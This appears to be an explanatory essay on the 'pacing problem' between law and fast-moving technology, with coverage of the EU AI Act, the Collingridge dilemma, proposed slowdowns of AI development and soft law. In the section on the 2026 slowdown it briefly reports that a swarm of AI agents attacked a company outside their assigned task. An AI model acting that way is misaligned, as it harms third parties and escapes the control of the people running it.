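# The pacing problem: why law falls behind AI and other emerging technologies

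## What the pacing problem is and why law falls behind

The pacing problem is the claim that law and ethical oversight adapt more slowly than the technologies they govern, and that the gap is growing. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) developed the claim for biotechnology, nanotechnology, robotics and information technology. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since taken it up. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in late 2022. Within months people were using ChatGPT in education, law and healthcare. Italy temporarily banned it over privacy concerns, and the European Union sped up negotiations on its AI Act so that the law would cover the kind of model behind ChatGPT.

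Hardly anyone disputes that law lags behind technology. It is harder to show whether the lag is growing, because that depends on both how fast technology changes and how fast institutions respond.

The law that falls behind is mostly hard law, meaning binding rules, such as a clean-air statute, that legislatures, agencies and courts make and the state can enforce. Soft law sets expectations but is not directly enforceable. It includes voluntary commitments, technical standards and codes of conduct, such as one that a group of laboratories writes for itself. People propose soft law as a substitute mainly because it is faster to make.

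### Where the idea came from

Complaints that law lags behind technology predate the term "pacing problem". In 1986 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on scientific matters, wrote that "technological change is now outpacing the legal structure that governs the system". In 2003 Steven Popper of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, described a bad choice facing governments. They could respond faster and risk ill-considered decisions, or keep to their usual timetable and matter less.

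Marchant and colleagues set out to turn this complaint into a research programme, the Pacing Project at Arizona State University. The university's Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics funded its first few years, and the project led to the 2011 book. Each of the book's three editors wrote an opening chapter from his own field.

Braden Allenby, an engineer, treats a technology as a system that remakes the institutions around it. His main example is the railway. Before it, English towns kept their own time, and London's clocks ran four minutes ahead of Reading's. A rail network needed one time for all its stations, yet the United States did not legally recognize regional standard time until 1918. Allenby thinks it is probably impossible to predict the effects of such a system before people adopt it. Joseph Herkert, who works on engineering ethics, asks whether humanoid robots and computers embedded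 in everyday surroundings require new ethical concepts or only a wider use of the old ones. Gary Marchant, a law professor, wrote the chapter on legal institutions, and later writers who refer to the pacing problem usually mean his argument there.

### Marchant's argument

Marchant begins with exponential growth, in which a quantity doubles at roughly fixed intervals. His best-known example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who went on to co-found Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. He later lengthened the period to between 18 and 24 months.

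Another of his examples is GenBank, a public database of DNA sequences. It held 606 sequences in 1982 and 108,431,692 in 2009, about 178,930 times as many. That is about 17.45 doublings in 27 years, or one about every 19 months. At that rate, a quantity grows more than ninefold in five years, a common interval for reviewing a regulation.

Marchant gives two reasons why law fails to keep up. First, legislators often write statutes as if the facts won't change after the vote. Second, the institutions that could correct those statutes are slowing down. Legislatures take up only a few of the issues before them, often after a disaster forces them to act, and may not return to a subject for decades. In 2011, every US environmental statute was past the date by which Congress had meant to renew it. A growing load of analysis and litigation slows agencies. Courts follow precedent, and a single case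 can take years to reach a final appeal.

The two reasons call for different remedies. A badly drafted statute can become outdated even when the legislature works quickly, and a slow agency can leave a well-drafted statute unenforced. Marchant concludes that society must either slow the technology or make law more adaptable, and he considers slowing it highly unlikely.

His three main cases show the two causes at work in different proportions.

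For years American states had missed federal limits on ozone, a component of smog. In the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, Congress gave states heavier obligations the further they were from compliance and the longer they needed to get there. It defined those obligations using the limit then in force, 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour. But the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review the limit every five years and revise it where appropriate. In 1997 the agency changed both how strict the limit was and how to measure it. The obligations were still tied to the old standard, and years of litigation and regulatory repair followed. Congress could have avoided this without foreseeing any new technology, because its own statute provided for the limit to be revised.

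**The Delaney Clause**, a 1958 amendment to US food law, banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Legislators thought carcinogens were rare and that regulators could keep them out of food. Later research suggested that at least half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses, and that most natural foods contain traces of potential carcinogens. The EPA and the Food and Drug Administration tried to exempt additives with trivial risks, but courts repeatedly held that only Congress could change the rule. Congress did not act until 1996, when it exempted pesticide residues but kept the ban for other additives. The law fell behind because it was rigidly drafted and Congress was slow to change it, while the agencies were willing to adapt but lacked the authority.

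A federal appeals court ruled on the government's antitrust case against Microsoft in 2001, about six years after the conduct at issue. The judges remarked that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry" and noted that the firms, products and market are likely to have changed by the time a court can assign liability. Antitrust law was general enough to cover software, but the procedure was slow. The delay caused the most trouble at the remedies stage, where the court had to consider what to do about obsolete programs.

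Of these, only Microsoft involves a fast-moving technology. Ozone and food additives are old hazards that scientists came to understand better, and a 38-year delay would leave almost any rule out of date, even if the world changed slowly. The cases are good evidence that rigid drafting and slow correction do damage, but they provide little evidence about whether the gap is growing. Marchant himself calls such examples anecdotal.

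What kind of damage the lag does is a question on which he follows the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses. She distinguishes four harms:

- Lawmakers may fail to impose suitable restrictions on a new risk. Marchant mentions reproductive technologies and genetic testing as fields that grew up without a comprehensive framework.
- People may not know how existing law applies to a new activity, as happened with questions of property and national jurisdiction on the internet.
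- Existing rules may cover too much or too little. The Delaney Clause covered additives whose risk was trivial.
- A rule may become obsolete because the facts that justified it have gone.

New legislation is the obvious answer only to the first harm on this list. A court can settle an uncertainty with one ruling, and an obsolete rule needs repeal. A count of missing AI statutes would therefore be a poor measure of the pacing problem.

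### Is technology accelerating?

The growth rates in Marchant's chapter are far higher for components and stored data than for measures closer to discoveries that might change how people live. Worldwide patent applications rose by an average of 4.7% a year between 1995 and 2005, a rate that doubles them in about 15 years. The number of scientific journals has also doubled about every 15 years, and the number of "important discoveries", by one count, has doubled every 20.

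All of these are also measures of volume. GenBank grew partly because the cost of sequencing fell by a factor of 100,000 in a decade. Doubling the number of entries in the database does not double the number of questions about genetics that a legislator faces. The relevant rate would be how often new activities arise that existing rules handle badly, and Marchant does not count those. He cites experts in nanotechnology, genetics and computing who all say that law is falling behind, which shows that the worry is widespread but not that the lag is longer than it was in the age of the railway.

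*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, compares the growth of output in several fields with the number of researchers working on it. Research productivity was falling in nearly every field they examined. Keeping chip density doubling on schedule took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips did keep improving, as Moore's law predicted, but the finding suggests that progress would have slowed without ever larger spending. That makes it harder to argue that technology speeds up by its own momentum. The data end well before today's AI systems, so the finding is a poor guide to how fast AI will move.

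Marchant could reply that even when the percentage growth rate is constant, each doubling adds as much as all the earlier ones together, while legislative sessions stay the same length. If a fixed share of new products raises legal problems, the backlog grows. This is plausible, but the fixed share is an assumption. The same reasoning also implies that law has fallen further and further behind since the eighteenth century, because his figure for the doubling of journals covers 250 years.

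### Are institutions slowing down?

Marchant says that legislatures, agencies and courts are all slowing. For legislatures and courts, he mostly describes why they are slow, and many of those reasons, such as precedent, are centuries old. The evidence that they are getting slower concerns agencies, where the slowing of rulemaking under growing procedural, analytical and litigation burdens is called ossification. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the EPA, used the word at a conference in 1990, and the law professor Thomas McGarity made it standard in a 1992 article.

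American agencies make most of their important rules by "notice and comment", in which they publish a proposal, invite the public to respond, and then issue a final rule with an explanation. According to McGarity, courts began in the 1970s to take a "hard look" at those explanations. Judges expected an agency to give detailed reasons, justify any change from past policy, and consider alternatives, and they could strike down a rule or send it back if the agency did not. Presidents added their own reviews, including cost-benefit analysis for major rules. Agencies responded by spending years building a record that would survive in court, or by avoiding rulemaking.

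Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, looked for ossification in rulemaking records. They collected all 2,792 notice-and-comment rules that the US Department of the Interior proposed from 1950 to 1990 and matched them to 2,718 final rules. They compared the years before 1976 with the supposedly ossified years after. Interior suited this comparison because its main agencies existed throughout the period, unlike the EPA, which dates only from 1970, and because its work ranges from endangered species to mining.

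The volume of rules did not fall. Interior issued nine proposals in 1950, typically between 40 and 70 a year by the late 1950s and early 1960s, and at least 70 a year from the late 1960s on, with a peak of 136 in 1988. Part of the early rise occurred because the department had long treated most of its work as exempt from the procedure and only gradually stopped doing so. The later figures are harder to attribute to such a change. The Fish and Wildlife Service regularly made more than 50 proposals a year in the 1980s, against 15 to 20 in the 1960s, although the Bureau of Indian Affairs made fewer than before. The average time from proposal to final rule differed only a little between the two periods. Most rules took less than a year, and the vast majority took less than two. Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence for serious or widespread ossification was mixed and fairly weak. They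 accepted that particular rules had stalled badly, including a long and failed attempt at workplace ergonomics standards.

The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes another doubtful result. In a 1992 analysis of 150 EPA rules, Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong found hardly any meaningful link between White House review and how long a rule took.

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the study had tested the wrong thing. He objected to its measure of time, its sample and its dividing date.

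Pierce argued that the measurement started too late, because agencies do the hard work before they publish a proposal. Wendy Wagner and colleagues had studied ninety EPA rules and found that they took an average of four years before the proposal and one and a half after it. At that ratio, a rule that took Interior two years from proposal to completion would have taken more than seven in total. The sample also mixed routine rules with contested ones. Pierce now specified that ossification affects only high-stakes controversies, roughly the hundred or so "economically significant" rules that US agencies issue each year. He also objected to dividing the data at the mid-1970s, because courts had begun to burden agencies earlier, and Supreme Court decisions in 1973 and 1978 had eased part of that burden.

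The point about the sample is the strongest. The first federal rule on a powerful new technology would nearly always be contested, so an average dominated by routine rules is a poor guide to how long it would take. But this point also weakens the one about the clock, because if most of Interior's rules were routine, they probably did not need years of preparation, and the EPA's ratio should not apply to them. Pierce also concedes that nobody had systematically studied a large set of economically significant rules. The evidence that those rules are slow came from case studies, often of a single rule.

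Pierce's argument about dates also fits poorly with the pacing problem. If agencies were already ossified before 1975, and the Supreme Court then partly freed them, the record is better evidence that agencies are slow than that they are getting slower. For a contrast, he goes back to 1852, when Congress created a board to stop steamboat boilers from exploding. The board had to give reasons for its actions but faced no other procedural demands and no court review, and within five years it had taken the steps needed to reduce the explosions. This is one case from a much smaller government, but it suggests that much of the delay comes from safeguards people added on purpose.

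Legislatures are busy, at least at the state level. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the number of the year before, and enacted almost 150. This suggests that legislatures are not simply paralyzed. But counting bills, like counting patents, measures only volume, and the new statutes could still miss the uses of AI that cause the most harm.

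### The case for slow law

Marchant does not think faster legal change is always better. People and firms plan around settled rules, and courts follow precedent partly to keep those rules predictable. A rule written too soon can also lock in an inferior technology. Marchant thought in 2011 that regulating nanotechnology would be premature, because its direction and risks were so uncertain that nobody could even define it well. In the early lawsuits over silicone breast implants, judges and juries had to decide whether the devices were safe before researchers had produced adequate data.

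He still maintains that the lag is a serious problem of a new kind for foundational technologies such as biotechnology and computing. His judgement is as much about stakes as speed. If a technology can do great and irreversible harm, a delay that was tolerable for food additives may not be tolerable, even if delays have not grown. The risk of such harm seems a sounder basis for concern than the growth curves, and it does not depend on proving that institutions have slowed.

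### The term in AI governance

Recent writers have broadened the term. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes three pacing problems, while Marchant described only one. It says that governance is slow, that research on making AI safe lags behind research on making it capable, and that technical standards take too long to develop. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, complained that an international standard on AI risk management had taken four to five years. Standards are soft law, so his example shows that rules made without a legislature can also be slow. The lag in safety research is a different kind of problem, because a regulator cannot require a test that nobody knows how to perform.

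*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) deals with AI that acts in the physical world through robots. It divides the lag into three parts: observational (how long changes take to appear in the data), institutional (how long institutions take to respond) and distributive (how long it takes to adjust the gains and losses). Robots may take over some of the tasks in a job without eliminating the job, and that change would not show up in employment statistics. Even a legislature that passed laws overnight would be late if it learned of the change two years after it happened. The paper also proposes to measure each delay, for instance by the time between an event and its appearance in official reports. The argument over growth curves and rule counts has lacked this sort of evidence. So far these are proposals for pilot projects, and the paper acknowledges that direct evidence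 on the deployment of such robots remains limited.

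## When to regulate: the Collingridge dilemma and slowing the technology

Even a government that could act quickly would have to decide when to act. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time they know the effects, changing it is slow and expensive. Later writers called this the Collingridge dilemma.

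One of Collingridge's examples is the motor car. In the 1900s a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised on untarred roads. By the time traffic deaths, congestion and exhaust fumes were obvious, people had built suburbs and whole industries around driving. A government could still tax petrol or require seat belts, but making towns less dependent on cars had become too expensive.

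Daniel Sarewitz, a science policy scholar who wrote a chapter of the 2011 book by Marchant and colleagues, points out that options for regulating a technology narrow as it becomes entrenched partly because vested interests have grown strong. A firm with millions of customers has more money to fight a rule than a start-up does, and its customers may take its side.

### Deciding without a forecast

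Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised decision-makers to expect mistakes and to prefer choices whose errors they could find quickly and correct cheaply. A country unsure of its future demand for electricity could, for instance, build several small power stations instead of one huge plant that takes ten years to build. If demand falls short, it can cancel the later ones. However, small stations may produce more expensive electricity, and the advice helps less when the first mistake does irreversible damage.

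Sarewitz distrusts forecasting too. From the late 1960s, supporters of "technology assessment" hoped that experts could estimate a technology's likely consequences and politicians could then choose among policies. Harvey Brooks, a founder of the study of postwar science policy, admitted in 1976 that political momentum and the balance of power among bureaucracies tended to determine the outcome.

Sarewitz would rather bring public debate into laboratories while researchers are still choosing what to build, an approach called anticipatory governance. His centre at Arizona State University tried it with nanotechnology. In March 2008 the centre gathered ordinary citizens at six sites across the United States for a month of discussions. Nearly all were optimistic about new technologies before and after the discussions, but they became more worried about risks, unequal access and the use of technology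 to enhance human abilities.

The forum is evidence that people will change their minds when they have time to deliberate, but much weaker evidence that deliberation changes the technology. When Sarewitz wrote, the centre was entering its fifth full year, and he said the hypothesis that such reflection steers research towards better results was still being tested. He suggested funding the approach with perhaps 2% of public research spending, which would not reach research that companies fund themselves.

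### Timing and speed are different problems

The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem are related, but a government could solve one and still have the other. People often conflate them. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, for example, describes the dilemma's question of timing as a problem of pacing.

Lawmakers can regulate a technology with good information and without great disruption only if they act after researchers understand its main harms and before society depends on it too much to change it easily. The pacing problem is that lawmakers take too long to respond within that period, and this mismatch is growing. The Collingridge dilemma is at its worst when society becomes dependent on the technology before researchers understand its harms, because even an immediate response would then come too late to change it easily.

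Faster adoption can make the dilemma worse by bringing E forward. Tekla Emborg notes in *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, Instagram two and a half years, and ChatGPT two months. User numbers are only a rough sign of dependence, since a person can stop using a chatbot more easily than a town can give up its roads. Faster adoption does not necessarily bring K forward at the same rate. If a hiring tool damages careers over a decade, rapid adoption gives researchers more careers to study, but they must still wait a decade to see the full damage.

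Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who thinks people should generally be free to innovate without asking permission, linked the pacing problem to the Collingridge dilemma in a 2018 essay. When technology changes faster than law, people come to rely on new products before regulators have decided how to handle them. Thierer sees a benefit in this gap because it lets inventors try things that a cautious regulator would have refused. He has a point when a product's risks fall on its users, who can weigh them against its benefits. His argument is weaker when the product might harm third parties, since a hiring tool can be popular with employers and still treat job applicants badly.

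The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, restates the problem for AI as an "evidence dilemma". According to the 2026 edition, AI's capabilities change quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Collingridge worried mainly that the technology would become hard to change, but in this version a bad rule can also become hard to change.

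Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, reasons in a similar way about the 2023 calls for a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a moratorium on training AI models more powerful than GPT-4. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense then because the models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. By 2026, he thinks, they could learn a great deal. He has a stake in this argument, since Anthropic spent those years building models. If he is right, though, good evidence about dangerous abilities arrives only when models have begun to acquire them, which leaves little time between acting too early and acting too late.

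### The AI Act as a test case

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The proposal covered AI systems designed for specific purposes and, as Emborg points out, did not define general-purpose AI. Nineteen months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Legislators then had to add duties for general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks. They were still arguing over the most powerful of these models in the last weeks of negotiation in 2023.

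The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which can seriously threaten people's health, safety or rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. In 2026 the EU postponed these duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744).

| Date | Event | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
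| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | 40 |
| February 2025 | First bans take effect | 46 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models begin | 52 |
| August 2026 | Original date for most high-risk duties | 64 |
| December 2027 | New date for those duties | 80 |
| August 2028 | New date for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) | 88 |

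These dates can be compared with a measure of AI progress from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a range of software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A January 2026 update put the doubling time since 2023 at a little over four months. Over 80 months, the length would double about 11 times at the first rate and nearly 19 times at the second.

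Eleven doublings multiply task length by about 2,000. If the trend holds, the high-risk duties will first apply to systems far more capable, at least at software, than the ones officials had in view when they drafted them. But the number of doublings is poor evidence of how badly the rules will fit. A duty to check hiring software for unfair rejections may suit a strong model as well as a weak one. And when the doubling time is short, any long delay will contain many doublings, whatever caused the delay.

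The 80 months consist of 40 months of lawmaking, 24 months that legislators gave companies to prepare, and 16 months of postponement. The speed of the technology probably accounts for some of the first 40 months, because ChatGPT's release reopened the question of what the Act should cover. Still, negotiators reached a deal about a year later. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took 52 months from proposal to entry into force and 76 months from proposal to application, without a comparable disruption. Compared with the GDPR, the AI Act moved fairly quickly until 2024.

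Lobbying also complicated the negotiations. Emborg describes companies pressing to keep the most powerful models out of the Act and encouraging the idea that slowing AI was impossible or strategically unwise. This is an early stage of the entrenchment Collingridge described. General-purpose models had been in wide use for only a year, but their makers already had enough influence to contest the rules.

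The last 16 months of delay had little to do with new capabilities. Companies were automating credit scoring and CV sorting long before ChatGPT. Legislators had expected companies to show compliance largely by following technical standards, but the European standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline for writing them. The European Parliament approved the postponement in June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, and its press release *AI Act* (2026) gave the reason as preventing legal uncertainty.

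Politics also contributed to the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that the language around the omnibus focused on cutting burdens and protecting Europe's competitiveness. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU only postponed this problem instead of fixing it. The 16-month delay was institutional, though nobody can say exactly how much of it came from late standards and how much from the wish to go easier on companies.

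The omnibus also contains evidence that the EU can move faster. Its ban on AI tools that generate sexual images of people without their consent takes effect in December 2026, six months after Parliament's vote. A prohibition like this can work without a large set of technical standards. The high-risk duties are harder to put into practice, but delaying them creates the problem Collingridge described, because employers and banks have another 16 months to build their procedures around systems that the Act does not yet require anyone to check.

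### The precautionary principle

Marchant's other strategy is to slow the technology. He identifies it with the precautionary principle, the view that regulators should hold back a technology whose risks are uncertain until someone has adequately shown that it is safe. The European Union has been the principle's strongest advocate, and the United States has been more sceptical.

*Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a 2001 study for the EU, makes the historical case for precaution. It documents fourteen examples, including asbestos and lead in petrol, in which governments and industry failed to heed signs of danger, harming public health and often the industry selling the product. Because there were warnings in every case, the examples support acting on early evidence more than they support holding back a technology before there is any evidence of danger. The study also cannot show how often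 warnings turn out to be false, because it collects only missed warnings.

Marchant's first main objection is that the principle is vague. It has dozens of formulations, and none specifies how much evidence of harm should trigger action, what a manufacturer must do to prove safety, how much risk is acceptable or how to weigh the benefits. Regulators could therefore apply it inconsistently. His second is that delay also causes harm. Nanotechnology might bring safer cancer treatments and cleaner energy, and holding it back would leave people with the diseases and pollution they already have. The principle could justify either restricting nanotechnology or promoting it, depending on the estimates used.

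He concludes that the governance of new technologies should include "some reasonable precaution", but that blocking them outright is unlikely and probably misguided, given the economic forces behind them and the benefits they promise. This argument is stronger against a ban than against a delay, because patients lose much less from a treatment that arrives six months late than from one that never arrives. The main objections to a short delay are that it would be difficult to get competitors to accept it and that the time might not be used well.

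### The attempted slowdown of 2026

In September 2026 Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, wrote that companies must slow, though not halt, the improvement of their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that was not part of their assigned task. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that AI companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

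In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to run it. No security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones.

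Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) instead estimates how long the delay postpones dangerous capabilities. A model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Eli Lifland belongs to, suggests a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay's effect.

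Waiting before using new models for research would do more, according to the same modelling. If the 14-day wait stayed in place for as long as AI was speeding up its own development, it would postpone AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants legislation to set the wait at 60 to 90 days initially. Lifland's group estimates that such a rule, if it applied to every improvement from January 2027, would postpone the same milestone by about three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians from wide distributions, and they depend on a model of how AI speeds up its own development that nobody has yet been able to test. If the estimates are right, even the longer wait would cause a delay less than a third as long as the 16 months by which the EU postponed its high-risk duties.

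Outsiders also have trouble telling a real delay from an ordinary gap between training runs. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work. Another replied that employees would probably reveal a fake pause. Evaluators inside the company could settle such questions more reliably, which is one reason Amodei's plan starts with them.

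Amodei and Lifland disagree most about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. He considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland's group thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the group is right about the time required, no company or country can slow down enough on its own.

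An agreement between companies to slow down raises a legal problem. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the companies' leaders formed an unlawful agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The plaintiffs say a slowdown would make their paid subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver to cover safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that companies need not wait for one.

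The suit adds to the risk that companies that slow down together will have to defend themselves in court, though its filing does not show that the companies broke the law. A joint slowdown would harm each company least because all of them would keep their places, while a company that delays alone may lose ground to its rivals. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has said that "there is no world" in which he would agree to exempt the companies.

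Marchant has so far been right to doubt that precaution would block a technology outright. The forecasters estimate that the training delay and the 14-day wait, which Anthropic adopted voluntarily, would gain only days or weeks. A slowdown required by statute would avoid both the antitrust problem and the penalty for going first. But Congress would have to pass it, and one reason for wanting a slowdown is that legislatures are slow.

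## Soft law: voluntary rules as a faster substitute

Ministries, companies, universities and standards bodies can write soft law on their own authority. They can rewrite it a month later, because it needs no vote in parliament and no official record that can withstand a court challenge. Its supporters hope it can fill the gap until binding rules arrive, or permanently where they never do.

In the closing chapter of the 2011 book by Marchant and colleagues, Marchant lists four advantages of soft law. It usually relies on cooperation, whereas regulation often sets agencies and companies against each other. It is relatively quick to adopt and revise. Several schemes can run at once, so people can try different approaches and drop the ones that fail. Governments can later "harden" a scheme by gradually turning it into binding rules.

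The main weakness of soft law is enforcement. A company that breaks a voluntary code pays no fine, so it needs another reason to comply. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021), Marchant gives an example from stem cell research. The top journals publish only work that follows agreed standards, and few biologists would risk being shut out of them. Insurers can apply similar pressure by refusing to cover companies that ignore a code. Courts can also hold a company liable for harm it caused by ignoring principles that its industry had accepted.

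### Coordinating many codes at once

Running several schemes at once can also cause confusion. By 2015 nanotechnology had more than a dozen significant soft law initiatives, including a European code of conduct for researchers and a risk framework that the chemical company DuPont wrote with the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group. Nobody had the job of reconciling them with one another or with existing regulation. In *Coordinating Technology Governance* (2015), Marchant and the ethicist Wendell Wallach proposed a "governance coordination committee" for each major emerging technology.

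The committee would keep track of existing and proposed rules, point out gaps and contradictions, and bring companies, officials, campaigners and researchers together to discuss them. For instance, if drones raised privacy problems that the aviation regulator would not address, the committee could ask industry and legislators who should deal with them and who should pay. It would look for voluntary solutions first and recommend legislation only where those were unavailable or insufficient. Marchant and Wallach thought AI would make a good pilot, because no agency was responsible for its risks and people had not yet taken fixed ideological positions.

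Such a committee could not compel anyone. Marchant and Wallach suggest that it could push an industry to regulate itself by warning that it would otherwise propose more bureaucratic laws, but the warning works only if companies expect legislators to listen. They also did not settle who would pay for the committee or whom it would answer to. An earlier body, the International Council on Nanotechnology, relied mainly on fees of $50,000 a year from industry members, which made some campaign groups reluctant to take part.

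### The record before AI

Most of the 2011 book's evidence on how voluntary programmes perform is discouraging. Kathleen Waugh and Marchant reviewed several programmes that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had run since 1991.

In the earliest programme, 33/50, the EPA asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. It approached about 8,100 businesses, and about 1,300 facilities took part. Releases fell by 56% between 1988 and 1995, which beat the target. But that figure includes companies that never joined and counts from three years before the programme began, so it does not show how much of the fall the programme caused.

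The EPA's Project XL, launched in 1995, addressed something close to the pacing problem. The agency waived some rules for companies that promised to pollute less than the law allowed. Intel was making 30 to 45 significant changes a year to its chip-making process, and such changes could require new permits. For Intel's plant in Chandler, Arizona, the EPA instead capped total air pollution and let the company change its process freely as long as it stayed below the cap. This probably saved Intel millions of dollars. But XL agreements took an average of 26 months to negotiate and cost more than $350,000 each, and critics doubted that the EPA had the legal power to waive the rules. The agency signed about 40 agreements and stopped accepting projects in 2003.

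The other two programmes did no better. The Common Sense Initiative of 1994 asked representatives of six industries, environmental groups and government to agree on simpler rules. Only four of its forty projects led to rule changes that the EPA acted on. Performance Track, which began in 2000, offered fewer routine inspections to companies that promised to exceed legal requirements. When the EPA's inspector general sampled 30 members, only two had met all their environmental commitments.

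Waugh and Marchant conclude that voluntary programmes tend to work better when companies face sanctions or ordinary regulation if they fail. The Common Sense Initiative included no such threat. The Dutch government did include one in its "covenants" with industry. Companies could choose whether to join, but the agreed targets were legally binding on those that did.

All these American programmes supplemented environmental statutes already in force, so they are better evidence about whether voluntary promises improve on existing rules than about whether such promises can replace missing ones. There is less reason to expect companies to keep a promise that no statute backs, as was long the case with AI.

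The social scientist Brian Rappert studied an attempt to fill a gap with codes of conduct. After the terrorist attacks of 2001, governments and scientific bodies discussed codes to stop biologists' work from being used in weapons. President George W. Bush called for a universal code that year, but by 2005 his government had decided that one was not feasible. Also in 2005, an international network of science academies issued five short principles for its nearly 100 members to build on. Rappert knew of only one member, the Dutch academy, that had responded by producing a code, and that code was advice for other organisations writing their own. The codes that scientific societies did adopt mostly restated existing standards and laws.

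Rappert thought the discussions had some value because they drew scientists into a problem that many had ignored. But the discussions were slow. British officials began in 2003 by asking how to take a code forward, and in 2008 they were still gathering lessons from other fields. People can write a code without a legislature, but they still have to agree on what it should require.

### The 634 programmes

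Soft law for AI multiplied much faster. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Marchant, of Arizona State University, compiled what was then the largest database of it. They searched worldwide for soft law programmes on AI governance that had appeared by the end of 2019, found 634, and labelled each with up to 107 variables and themes. *How soft law is used in AI governance* (Brookings, 2021) reports that about 90% of the programmes dated from 2017 to 2019. Public bodies had created 36% of them, so soft law is far from being only industry self-regulation.

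Only about 30% of the programmes publicly mentioned any way of enforcing or implementing them, and even staff training or an internal committee could count. *Soft law 2.0*, another account of the database, reports that 79% of the programmes were recommendations, strategies or sets of principles. Just 16 were certification or voluntary programmes, and 12 were voluntary moratoriums or bans. The database is good evidence that organisations can produce soft law quickly, but it does not measure whether it changed anyone's behaviour.

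*Procurement in AI Soft Law Governance Programs* forecast that soft law would be the dominant form of AI governance "for the foreseeable future". This has probably held by number of documents, but binding law has grown faster than the forecast suggests. The EU's AI Act is in force, and American states have passed many AI laws, including ones in California and New York on the most advanced models. Soft law often fills in the details of such statutes. Hadfield and Clark (2026) observe in *Regulatory Markets* that governments have turned to outside technical standards bodies in almost all their efforts to regulate AI.

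### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting publicly on the models' limitations. They were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues.

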